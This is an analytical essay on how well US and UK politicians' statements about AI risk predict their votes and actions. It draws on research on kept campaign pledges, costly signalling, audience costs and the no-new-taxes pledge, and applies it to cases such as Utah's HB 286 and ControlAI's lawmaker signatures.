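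Parties outside the executive also see a fair number of their pledges fulfilled. A pledge counts as fulfilled if the policy happened, whoever brought it about, and opposition pledges often come true because the governing party made the same promise or because any government would have adopted the policy. So a 60 percent rate doesn't show that promising made the policy 60 points more likely. If a government carries out 60 percent of its own pledges and 45 percent of its rivals', even the 15-point difference combines the effect of the promise with the party's own preference for the policy, which it would have had without the promise.

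### Open economies and broken promises

Schneider and Thomson (2023) report in *Globalization and Promissory Representation* that governing parties keep fewer promises in countries more exposed to economic globalisation. In a later book, they estimate that the probability of a promise being fulfilled is 81 percent when an economy's openness is two standard deviations below the average in their data, and 50 percent when it is one standard deviation above. They control for the type of government, growth and other influences.

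They propose three reasons. Trade agreements and other international law rule out some policies, companies with interests abroad lobby against other policies or threaten to leave, and shocks from the world economy make some promises unaffordable. The statistics support the second reason best. Actual flows of trade and money are clearly associated with broken promises, while the evidence on formal trade rules is weaker, and a direct measure of economic uncertainty showed no effect. The effect is largest for left-wing parties and too small to detect among the more right-wing ones. Parties don't respond by promising less.

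A pledge to put strict rules on AI companies looks like the kind of pledge that open economies make hard to keep, because a company can say that it will lose ground to foreign rivals or train its models elsewhere. Promises to regulate AI might therefore be broken somewhat more often than the average promise. How much more often can't be worked out from the estimate, which covers whole party programmes from the 1970s to the 2010s and has not been repeated for AI.

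### Individual members of Congress

A party in government can carry out a programme, but a single member of Congress can only vote, sponsor bills and try to persuade colleagues. The research closest to a test of politicians' AI statements therefore compares what individual candidates said with what they did in office. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises* (Ringquist and Dasse, 2004) matched candidates' answers to the 1996 National Political Awareness Test, a policy questionnaire, with their roll-call votes on environmental bills in the 105th Congress, which sat from 1997. Wynes cites the study as showing a relationship between what candidates say and the choices they make as legislators.

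Later work was less flattering to politicians. In *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress*, Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor (2013) concluded that members "routinely defect" from their environmental promises. Members were much more likely to break promises to protect the environment than promises in the other direction. Whether they defected depended on partisanship, the influence of constituents and of the majority party, and the likely effect on policy.

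Members' promises can predict their votes even if members routinely break them. Suppose that 70 percent of members who promised to support clean-air rules vote for them, as do 20 percent of members who promised to oppose them. The first group has broken its word 30 percent of the time, yet knowing the promises makes the votes much easier to predict. But if nearly everyone in the first group is a Democrat and nearly everyone in the second a Republican, party alone might predict the votes just as well. The share of promises kept doesn't show whether promises help predict votes once party is known. Testing that requires comparing, within each party, members who made the promise with members who didn't.

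Matching a questionnaire answer with a vote also takes judgement. A candidate who ticks a box in favour of stronger clean-water rules has not said which bill she would accept, so some apparent defections could be disagreements over details. Candidates who filled in the questionnaire may also differ from those who ignored it, perhaps because they had less to fear from committing to a position.

The asymmetry that Ringquist and colleagues found is the most useful result for AI. If it carries over, a promise to regulate AI companies is less reliable than a promise to leave them alone. Environmental regulation is a reasonable comparison, because in both cases the benefits are spread thinly across the public and the costs fall on a few firms that can afford lobbyists. But both parties had settled positions on the environment by the 1990s, whereas many members of Congress have cast hardly any votes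 on AI.

Tracy Sulkin studied a weaker kind of commitment than a pledge, the themes that congressional candidates emphasized in their campaigns. According to Thomson and colleagues, she found in *Campaign Appeals and Legislative Action* (2009) that these themes correlate with relevant legislative activity once the candidates are in office. Most talk about AI is more like these themes than like pledges, because a candidate can emphasize AI without promising anything in particular.

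But a measure of emphasis doesn't capture which policies a member favors. One who campaigns on AI might later write safety rules or a bill that overrides them, and both would count as follow-through. Campaigning on AI could also correlate with introducing AI bills without the campaign having any effect on the member. Someone who sits on a technology committee, or whose district has many software engineers, has reasons to do both, so an observer who knew her committee and district might have predicted the bills without seeing her advertisements.

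A politician's campaign can also show how much weight to give party when predicting their votes. *Outcome Consequential Campaigning* (2024), a working paper, contrasts two California Democrats who ran for the House in 2012. Scott Peters's material stressed his support among Republicans and independents and his record of finding common ground. Tony Cárdenas said openly that he wanted to raise $1 million for other Democrats' campaigns to help the party win a majority. A forecaster would reasonably give party more weight for Cárdenas than for Peters.

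### Using these rates for AI

Pledge studies find that politicians keep about 60 percent of their promises, but that rate can't be used as the chance that a senator who warns about AI will act, mainly because most remarks about AI are not pledges. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, promised nothing when he said that AI could destroy the world. The researchers left such statements out of their counts.

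The pledges counted come from party programmes, which party factions fight over, rivals quote and journalists check. A remark in a television interview gets much less of this attention. Politicians therefore probably keep specific off-the-cuff promises less often than manifesto promises, though no one has measured this for AI.

Most people who talk about AI risk also don't govern. A backbench House member who promises to make AI companies liable for catastrophes can sponsor a bill and vote for it, so it is fair to judge her on whether she did. Applying the 59 percent rate to her would blame her for the decisions of the president and 534 colleagues. Rates of kept promises suit a party that can act on its promises, such as Labour, which promised before the 2024 British election to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Because Labour had a large majority and no coalition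 partner, its baseline was roughly the 86 percent rate.

From January 2027 the Democrats will be between these two positions, controlling Congress but not the presidency. Thomson and colleagues found that American parties without the presidency did fairly well at keeping their promises, and those parties controlled Congress in most of the periods studied. But the American data run from 1977 to 2001, so the average is not much help in judging whether a Democratic Congress could win as many concessions from President Trump on AI.

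The promises politicians keep may also be the easy ones. Parties kept 89 percent of their promises to leave something as it was. Excluding those promises lowers the rate for governing parties only from 59 to 56 percent (4,373 of 7,792), because parties don't often promise to change nothing. Such promises are common on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson made one when he ruled out a moratorium on AI development, and an observer should have put the chance that he would keep it at around nine in ten before considering his sincerity.

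Some promises of change are also harder to keep than others. NOTUS reports that the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Nearly every member voted for it, whether or not they had promised to act on faked images. A promise to license the most powerful AI models would be far harder to keep, and a member who kept it would deserve much more credit. A single "promise-keeping rate on AI" that averaged the two would not describe either accurately.

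Some evidence suggests that parties also make promises that are hard to keep. Thomson and colleagues found that parties governing in coalitions or weak economies keep a smaller share of their promises than other parties do. If parties adjusted their promises to what they expected to deliver, those in harder conditions would promise less and keep about the same share as everyone else. In their platforms, Republicans regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which had almost no chance of passing. Parties make such promises partly to show commitment to important supporters, and politicians may well do the same for voters who fear AI.

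### How much of the "critical" label is party

Party matters even more for AI statements than for pledges, because a politician's party predicts what she will say as well as how she will vote. NOTUS sorted members partly by their statements and partly by their bills, and classified nearly 60 percent of 134 Democrats and less than 15 percent of 118 Republicans as "critical." That is about 80 Democrats and at most 17 Republicans, so at least about 82 percent of the critical members were Democrats, compared with 53 percent of all 252 members.

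The party split is nearly reversed in the column for members "positive" about AI, which includes nearly 70 percent of Republicans and less than 15 percent of Democrats. About four in five positive members are therefore Republicans. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that "the less government is involved in this, the better." A vote against AI regulation would be consistent with both his statement and his party affiliation.

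Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans vote for a bill to regulate AI, and within each party the critical members vote exactly like everyone else. The "critical" label then doesn't improve on predictions from party alone, but it can seem to predict votes well if the parties are analyzed together.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical members | 80 | 17 | 76% |
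| Other members | 54 | 101 | 38% |

Critical members are twice as likely as other members to vote for the bill, but only because a larger share of them are Democrats. Among Democrats, 90 percent of both critical and other members vote yes. Among Republicans, 10 percent of both groups do.

Adding back the dozen Democrats who left the critical column after complaining would change this calculation little, bringing the number of critical Democrats to about 92 and raising the Democratic share to 84 percent. The three independents NOTUS classified hardly matter either. A bigger uncertainty is that NOTUS left more than half of Congress unclassified because it found too little material, and members who say little about AI may depend more on their party leaders when voting on it.

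The label could improve on a prediction from party alone when a member's statements go against their party. That makes a critical Republican more worth watching than one of the 80 critical Democrats, but there are at most 17 critical Republicans. If 10 percent of all Republicans vote for a bill, we would expect one or two of the 17 to do so even if the label has no predictive value. Three would be weak evidence that it does. Five or more would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so that would be decent evidence that the label helps predict Republicans' votes beyond what party alone predicts.

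One objection to subtracting party in this way is that politicians' statements can shape their party's position. If Democrats end up supporting AI regulation because many of them became frightened of AI and said so, their statements helped create the party line. Subtracting party would then hide part of the reason the party moved. This is less of a problem for predicting one member's vote, since a forecaster can look up where her party stands by then. But a statement made before the parties divided on AI may deserve more credit than the same statement made afterwards, because party was a worse guide before the split.

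A baseline also needs more than party. For Marsha Blackburn, it should include her committee seat, her earlier votes on technology companies and the Tennessee voice-imitation law that she had reason to protect. Each added fact leaves less for her statements to explain. It also requires more members to compare her with, and very few Republican senators come from states with such a law. In practice, a researcher can hold party and perhaps one or two other facts constant before the groups become too small to compare.

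## Weighing what the statement cost the speaker

After accounting for party, a campaign group still can't predict how a short list of members will vote on AI, such as the 17 or fewer Republicans whom NOTUS marked as critical. It can sort their statements by what each speaker gave up or risked by making them. A Republican who attacks AI companies while the White House is telling her to stop may risk much more than one who says the same thing on a friendly podcast.

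A politician's losses from making a statement help predict their later actions only if someone who didn't mean it would have lost more, as with education in Spence's signaling model. The useful estimate is therefore how much a politician with no intention of acting on AI would have lost by making the same statement.

### Four ways to pay

The vocabulary comes from the study of war. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can convince a rival that it will fight. A state ties its hands by doing something that hurts it only if it later backs down, such as making a threat in public. It sinks costs by accepting an immediate loss that doesn't change how attractive fighting is compared with giving in.

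Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Those distinctions allow four combinations, of which Fearon had named two. Quek called the others installment costs, which the sender incurs in the future whether or not it keeps its word, and reducible costs, which it incurs in advance and can recover by keeping its word. In 2023 CSET applied all four to AI, but mostly to governments and companies. For example, a government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, and a company can take on a reducible cost by investing in models that are easier to interpret. The categories need some adjustment to fit individual politicians.

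A candidate commits herself when she promises in an advertisement to vote for a particular bill requiring outside audits of frontier AI models. Breaking that promise hurts her politically only if the bill reaches a vote, someone notices what she did, and enough voters care. Most warnings about AI don't commit the speaker in this way, because no vote could contradict them.

Refusing donations from AI companies is a sunk cost, because the candidate loses the money however she later votes. She remains free to side with the companies next year. Her refusal is still informative because it costs an insincere candidate more. A candidate who intends to side with the companies could have expected their money for years, while one who intends to regulate them would probably have lost it anyway.

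A senator who hires a full-time AI adviser takes on an installment cost, because the salary comes out of a limited office budget every month. In Quek's example of a military base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and the years of maintenance are installments. Quek expects observers to discount installments, partly because the sender may stop paying. The senator can let her adviser go after the election, so keeping him for two years is better evidence of her commitment than announcing the hire.

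Reducible costs are less familiar but may be common in legislatures. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out, which makes leaving easier and the threat more believable. A legislator who has spent a year working out the details of an AI bill will find each later step easier if she carries on, and will have wasted the year if she gives up. Lost popularity may also be recoverable. Quek notes that a government that raises taxes for defence loses support at first but may regain it if war comes and the decision turns out to have been right. A legislator whose colleagues laughed at her worries about AI could benefit in the same way after a serious accident, provided she had not dropped the subject.

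Most real acts burden the speaker in several ways. A legislator who sponsors a bill that her party's president opposes uses staff time on it, faces criticism while the bill is pending and would be embarrassed to abandon it. These burdens give different reasons to expect her to follow through. The staff time is mainly evidence of how much she already cared. The prospect of embarrassment also changes her incentives, so it could keep her committed to the bill even if she began to lose interest.

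### How well observers read the price

In December 2017, Quek tested how 1,707 American adults responded to each kind of cost. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Quek randomly varied the kind of cost X faced and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the tied-hands version, for example, X would incur that cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

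| Kind of cost | Free threat (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were more believable than free ones in every version except the installment one, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A low cost helped only when X could recover it. In the other three versions, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to send a bigger one. Similarly, if a House member says that AI could end humanity and then only joins a caucus, listeners might reasonably wonder why she did no more.

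The column for free threats is a reason to be careful with the others. A threat that costs X nothing is the same threat in all four versions, so the scores should be about equal, yet they range from 3.11 to 4.45. With roughly 140 people in each group, chance is unlikely to have produced such a large gap, so the wording presumably did. The gap of 1.34 points is bigger than the effect of a high sunk cost (0.85) and nearly three times the effect of tying hands. The experiments are therefore better evidence that costs can affect credibility than they are of which kind of cost works best.

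They also measured only what observers believe, while a forecaster wants to know what senders do. An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), covered both in three experiments in which one participant could pay to back up a threat and another then decided whether to give way. Quek randomly gave some senders a strong reason to carry out the threat, and these senders were more likely to pay. Contrary to the senders' expectations, receivers gave way about as often to a free threat as to a paid one. Free threats worked on 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in a laboratory.

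The result about senders is encouraging for anyone trying to predict votes. Senders who paid tended to be more committed, and although receivers didn't use this information, a campaign group that tracks what politicians give up to make their statements may learn something most voters miss. The result about receivers is less helpful, because politicians presumably notice what their audiences respond to. If donors and voters welcome a statement that required no sacrifice as warmly as one that did, even a committed politician has little reason to make the sacrifice.

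*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) found a mismatch in the other direction. Participants trusted promises more often when they took more effort to make, but the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say that promises made with more effort were more reliable, so something other than a judgement about honesty may have influenced them. Effort of this kind, like the hour-long Senate speech, is probably about as hard for dishonest people as for honest ones. A long and moving speech about extinction could win over an audience without making the speaker's vote any easier to predict.

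### Whether anyone punishes a retreat

Tying hands works only if backing down would hurt the speaker. International relations scholars use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and then retreating. In 2007 Michael Tomz tested whether audience costs exist by describing a crisis to ordinary citizens and varying how their leader behaved. Participants disapproved more of a leader who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out.

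Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger objected in 2016 that this comparison mixes citizens who dislike the inconsistency with citizens who dislike that the leader threatened force at all. Similarly, a senator who proposes a strict AI bill and then drops it may lose support among voters who never wanted the bill. Those voters would also have disliked her for going ahead, so their anger gives her no reason to keep her word.

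Fearon's theory also requires the other side to understand that a leader who makes an empty threat loses support at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine that a foreign country was in dispute with the United States over an American military base. In one version the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other he made no threat. The share who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Threats also raised the share who expected an attack, by 21.8 points when the country was a democracy and by 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship.

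The similar results for democracies and dictatorships are puzzling, because elections are the usual reason for expecting leaders to suffer when they back down. Takei and colleagues conclude that dictators can also make it hard for themselves to back down, and cite research suggesting that many of them do face punishment at home. People may also assume that a leader who backs down will suffer, without thinking much about who would punish him. Observers of AI politics could make the same mistake by assuming that a senator will suffer for breaking a promise that hardly any of her voters have heard of.

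Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that audience costs rarely matter in real crises. They thought leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out, and that citizens care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said before. They added that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not act during the Cuban missile crisis as if he understood how much retreating would hurt Kennedy politically. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

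Historical cases may understate these costs, though. Takei and colleagues point out that a rival may concede early to a leader who would clearly suffer for backing down, so the crises that historians study are disproportionately ones where the costs were low. Broken promises probably understate the costs in a similar way. Politicians who expect to suffer for breaking a promise about AI will tend to keep it or not make it, so the broken promises an observer can find come mainly from politicians who expected to get away with it.

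Snyder and Borghard's claim that leaders prefer vague threats fits most of what politicians say about AI, so a specific promise is unusual enough to deserve attention. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, in which broken election pledges often affected people's view of a government more than kept ones. A politician who makes a promise that others can check therefore risks losing more by breaking it than she would gain by keeping it. If she makes one anyway, she probably expects to keep it or expects it never to come to a vote.

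### The no-new-taxes pledge

The promise not to raise taxes is a well-studied example of tying hands in American politics. Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group led by Grover Norquist, created the Taxpayer Protection Pledge in 1985. Federal signers promise to oppose all increases in marginal income tax rates, and any net reduction in deductions and credits unless further rate cuts offset it. The group considers a signature binding for as long as the signer holds the office, according to its *About the Pledge*. It also publishes signers' names and attacks politicians who support tax increases.

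In 2011, during the fight between Congress and President Obama over the federal debt limit, Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested how much voters punish politicians for breaking the pledge. They asked survey respondents to choose between unnamed senators, one of whom had signed the pledge but later supported reducing the deficit with both higher taxes and spending cuts. According to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012), even respondents who agreed with that policy called the senator who broke the pledge dishonest and spineless. In a race between a Republican who had signed and a Democrat who hadn't, breaking the pledge would hurt the Republican unless 98 percent of voters wanted higher taxes.

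So voters who dislike the pledge help to enforce it. The paper's abstract, reprinted in The American Prospect (2012), presents this as an alternative to the two ways interest groups usually secure commitments, which are choosing politicians who already agree with them and punishing those who break their word. If the finding also holds for AI policy, a candidate who promised to vote for compulsory testing of AI models and then voted against it would lose support even among people who don't care about AI, as long as they found out.

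The experiment probably overstates how much support a politician would lose by breaking the pledge. The journalist Ezra Klein objected that respondents knew nothing about the senators except what they had done about the pledge, whereas real voters know a lot about their representatives, especially long-serving ones. He thought that someone like Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma senator with a strong personal following, might survive breaking the pledge. Respondents also learned about the broken pledge from the experimenters, but a real opponent would have to pay for advertisements to tell voters about it.

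Many politicians think George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election because he agreed to higher taxes in 1990 after promising "no new taxes". Gale and Kelly (2004), in *The "No New Taxes" Pledge*, doubt this. Bush's approval fell around the time he signed the 1990 budget deal, but it rose to about 90 percent by March 1991, around the first war with Iraq, before falling to 35 percent in July 1992. It is hard to see why a tax increase that voters had seemingly forgiven would have caused the second fall. Still, politicians who believe it did have a reason to keep a pledge not to raise taxes.

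Few statements about AI bind politicians as tightly as the tax pledge. The pledge is short, it tells signers how to vote, and it is backed by a group that has spent decades embarrassing people who break it. It is also easier to keep than a promise to regulate AI, because a signer only has to vote no, while a politician who promises regulation needs a bill to vote for and usually needs colleagues to help pass it. The pledge studies also find that promises to leave things as they are have the best record, so even if every signer kept the tax pledge, that would be a poor guide to whether politicians will keep promises of new AI rules.

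### Does signing change votes?

Signers of the tax pledge vote for low taxes, but we can't tell from their votes whether signing matters beyond party, because so few Republicans haven't signed. By June 2004, 258 members of Congress had signed. Gale and Kelly report that between 98 and nearly 100 percent of the signers who voted backed each of the tax cuts of 2001, 2002 and 2003, though the pledge doesn't require votes for tax cuts. All but four signers were Republicans, and only nine Republican senators and fewer than 20 House Republicans had not signed. Signing still follows party closely. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Commends Pennsylvania Pledge Signers Ahead of May 19 Primary* puts the signers at 88 percent of Republicans in Congress and no Democrats.

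Signing the pledge was a poor predictor of what politicians did on issues its text didn't mention. Supporters of the pledge hoped to limit the size of government, yet 86 percent of the signers who voted supported the 2003 Medicare prescription drug bill, which Gale and Kelly call the largest entitlement increase in decades. Signing an AI statement may be just as poor a predictor on issues outside its text. A legislator who endorses a statement about human extinction has not promised anything about chatbots for children or the price of electricity near data centres.

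The Senate's April 2012 vote on the "Buffett rule", a minimum tax of 30 percent on millionaires, allows a rough comparison between Republicans who had signed the pledge and those who hadn't. About seven in ten Americans favoured the tax. WBUR reports that 41 of the 47 Republican senators had signed, and none of them voted for it. The only Republican who voted for it was Susan Collins, who had refused to sign. The other five non-signers could have voted for a popular tax without breaking a promise and didn't, which suggests that most of the signers would have opposed it anyway.

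State legislatures are more useful, because Republicans in some of them have split both over signing the Taxpayer Protection Pledge and over taxes. In the 2014 campaign, all 25 Republicans who won seats in Nevada's Assembly said they wanted lower taxes, and ten of them had signed the pledge. The legislature then considered the largest tax increase in the state's history. Nine of the ten signers voted against it and 12 of the 15 non-signers voted for it, according to *Why the Taxpayer Protection Pledge has predictive power* in the Nevada Appeal. Its author, Victor Joecks, worked for a free-market think tank.

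The 25 had made the same campaign promises, so those promises didn't help predict who would oppose the increase. Their signatures on the pledge would have helped a great deal. If the three remaining non-signers voted no, 9 of the 12 opponents had signed, compared with 1 of the 13 supporters. This is one vote in one state, picked by an advocate of the pledge, but it illustrates what a costly signal can add when everyone's speeches sound alike.

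Joecks believes that signing helped cause those votes. He argues that lobbyists soon give up on a legislator who has committed herself in writing and spend the session working on her undecided colleagues, most of whom eventually give in. This is plausible, and it would mean that a pledge protects its signers from pressure as well as exposing them to punishment. But the ten may already have been the firmest opponents of taxes, and his figures fit that explanation equally well.

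The pledge performed much worse in Arkansas. Conduit For Action's *The “No Tax Pledge”* (2019) looked at 23 legislators who had promised to vote against "any and all efforts to increase taxes". Conduit For Action, an anti-tax group, opposed seven tax bills that year, and 21 of the 23 voted for at least two of them. The other two voted for none, as did at least four non-signers. The group's count is strict, because it includes two bills whose supporters described the charges as fees and one that asked the public to vote on a sales tax for roads. Some signers argued that letting voters decide was not the same as raising a tax, but everyone who voted for that bill also voted for at least one of the others.

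Arkansas also produced some direct evidence that the pledge changed votes. Independent Arkansas' *An oath and a pledge* reports that at least two legislators, deciding whether to let the public vote on the highway tax, said they had followed Norquist instead of their own consciences. Five members didn't vote on a $1 fee for state police pensions, and the columnist suspected that the pledge was the reason. Counting only yes and no votes would miss such an effect.

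*Tea and Sympathy* (2014) compares politicians who signed the same pledge at different times. During the 2011 debt-limit dispute, the Tea Party movement asked Republicans in Congress to sign its "Cut, Cap, and Balance" pledge. Early signers were very conservative and opposed the compromise that ended the dispute. Some later, less conservative signers broke the pledge and voted for the compromise. The study attributes the signatures to both pressure from activists and sympathy with their aims, and concludes that movements work well with politicians who already agree with them but struggle to win over the undecided.

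This suggests that signing mostly identifies politicians who would have voted that way anyway, although Arkansas shows that it sometimes does more. The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know how a particular signer will vote, but it should matter to a campaign group that wants more signatures. If signatures mainly reveal existing commitment, politicians who sign only after repeated requests will be less reliable than those who signed at once, and the group's list will predict votes less well as it grows. Researchers could check for this if the group recorded when each politician signed and how often it had to ask.

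Politicians who signed a statement under pressure may also stop cooperating when the pressure ends. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), an article on how states signal their intentions, describes this problem with rising powers, which may behave well while other states can constrain them and stop once they are too strong to be constrained. Similarly, a candidate who endorses AI rules during a close primary because voters want them could feel much freer to drop that position after winning a six-year Senate term.

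### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI, a campaign group, asks British politicians to support a public statement that acknowledges concern that AI poses an extinction risk to humanity and calls for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. One in three supported the campaign when asked, which would be about 24 people. Just over a third of those she met were MPs, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

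The signatures are somewhat informative because most of the lawmakers asked did not sign. People told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, which suggests that signing carried some risk of ridicule.

Signing carried little risk apart from ridicule. The statement named no bill, so a signer could vote against nearly any AI bill and say it was the wrong kind of regulation. Members of the House of Lords are not elected, so voters can't remove them. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many politicians presumably signed after a single 45-minute briefing. In her advice to other campaigners, she acknowledges that a complicated argument can persuade someone in the moment but soon lose its effect.

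García Martínez also warns that politicians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looks for actions, such as introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. Sponsoring an event takes time and associates a member with the cause in front of colleagues, so it is stronger evidence of support than a signature alone. It would be useful to know how many signers also did this. ControlAI reported the one-in-three figure itself, and it covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, so the share of all parliamentarians who would sign is probably lower.

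### A Utah bill and a White House letter

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives and a former sales manager at Google, risked more than ControlAI's signers did. In 2026 he sponsored HB 286, a state bill on frontier AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's main provisions would have required developers earning at least $500 million a year to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

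On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, but some accounts say its supporters withdrew it. The difference matters a little, because if Fiefia gave the bill up in response to the letter, he sacrificed less for it than he would have by forcing his colleagues to vote.

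Fiefia had sponsored the bill before the letter arrived, when he may not have expected such strong opposition from a president of his own party. His later actions are better evidence, because by then he knew about that opposition. On 16 June, a week before a primary in which he was challenging a sitting Republican state senator, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in a draft US House bill. Signing with so many others reduced the risk, but a candidate who wanted to make peace with the White House could easily have left his name off.

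He won the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, but the value of his stand as a signal depends on what he expected to lose when he took it, not on the result. Voters may also have backed him for other reasons. Still, other Utah Republicans now have some evidence that a politician can defy the White House on AI and win easily, so the next one who does it will be taking a smaller risk, and observers should give that stand less weight.

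It is also unclear which danger Fiefia was willing to make sacrifices to address. HB 286 would have required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots, and a law he sponsored the year before lets people move their data from one social media service to another. That record fits a politician who distrusts large technology companies in general as well as one who fears losing control of AI. Yoder argues that signals of cooperation between states are often ambiguous in this way, because the receiver can't tell which issue motivated the sender. An observer could reasonably expect Fiefia to support another bill like HB 286, but should be less confident about a bill concerned only with catastrophic risks. In 2027 he will sit in the chamber where HB 286 died, and could introduce it again.

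### Money spent against a candidate

Opponents can also make a position politically riskier. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. Like Fiefia, Bores had taken his position before he knew exactly who would punish him for it. A candidate who first calls for strict AI rules after seeing such a campaign knowingly accepts that risk, so her statement deserves more weight than the same statement would have a year earlier.

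A candidate who takes a position on AI may expect to lose support that they would have kept by staying quiet about it, and outsiders can only estimate how much. The amount a committee spends against the candidate doesn't measure that expected loss. Some of the money goes to races that the candidate would have won or lost anyway, and some candidates may even gain from it, by raising money as the person AI companies most want to stop.

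A political committee's choice of targets is also evidence of how candidates would act in office. Its donors have a strong incentive to predict this accurately, because they waste their money if they attack someone who would never have regulated them. But they may also target a candidate because she looks easy to beat or because her defeat would frighten other candidates, and an observer would need to rule out those reasons before treating the attack as a forecast.

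Heavy spending against a politician can make her later behaviour harder to predict, even if she wins. A House member who has survived one expensive race knows that the committee that opposed her can return in two years, and that it might leave her alone if she voted quietly with the industry. Her campaign shows that she was willing to face that opposition once. Her first AI votes in office, with the next race in view, are a better test of whether she will face it again.

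## Telling a broken commitment from a changed position

A politician who acts against what she said about AI may never have meant it. She may also have learned something since, the bill may have changed, her party may have taken a position, or an election may have given her power she lacked before. Observers tend to conclude that she was insincere, but a forecaster has to tell these explanations apart because they imply different things about her next vote. Her next warning deserves little weight if she was insincere, whereas a politician who was reacting to a rewritten bill may do what she said if the old wording comes back.

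A politician also can't break a commitment she never made. If she says she opposes a bill, she has stated her position on that text at that time. Saying she will vote against any bill that overrides state AI laws is a commitment, because it covers bills not yet written. Many commitments come with conditions, and a politician who promised to support a bill "if it includes outside audits" does not break that promise by opposing a version without them.

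| Cause of the mismatch | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | She tells different audiences different things in the same month | She keeps to her position when it hurts her |
| New information | She changes soon after a specific event, and so do politicians with other interests | Colleagues who shared her view and saw the same event didn't move |
| A changed bill | The new text removes what she had objected to | The new text differs only in parts she never mentioned |
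| A new party line | Her colleagues change at the same time and give the same reasons | She moves before her party does, or against it |
| Power gained or lost | She changes soon after an election or a new appointment, and her stated aims stay the same | Her power was the same before and after |

A politician's reversal often has several possible causes at once. An election, for example, can change both who controls a committee and what the parties want. The most helpful evidence is often a comparison with someone who was exposed to one cause but not another, such as a Republican who read the same accident report as a Democrat who changed her mind. Anyone can think of a good reason afterwards, so a condition that a politician stated before changing course is much better evidence than one she gave when reporters asked.

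### How AI became a party issue

New party lines could explain more mismatches between politicians' statements about AI and their later actions than any other cause, because many members of Congress first spoke about AI before the parties had settled positions on it.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party fight: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, which outside groups take part, and which existing policy field the subject becomes attached to. For example, a bill on AI in policing can get caught up in the parties' existing dispute over policing. The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early support crossed party lines, partly because neither party owned the issue and legislators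 deferred to nonpartisan experts. Sponsors could also steer a bill towards the least contentious policy field, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Agreement became harder as lobbyists coordinated better and legislators moved from mild measures to firmer ones.

The study is a limited guide to Congress because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part. Its case studies also covered only laws that passed, which leaves out any bills that failed because of partisanship. But the same four triggers are easy to find in Washington.

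At a Senate Judiciary hearing on rules for AI on 16 May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI companies, auditing them and creating a new federal regulator. On 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Ted Cruz and others talked mostly about beating China and the burden of European and state rules. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the two hearings. Its author opposes broad regulation and calls the earlier debate "fear-based", but the change he describes is hard to dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for regulation at the first hearing and said at the second that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

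Comparing the hearings exaggerates how far individual senators moved. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and Republicans in 2025, and different committees held the hearings, so different people chose the subject and the witnesses. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that held the 2023 hearing, was in January 2026 still on Roe's list of members who took AGI seriously. Following the same senators through both years would better show whether they changed their minds.

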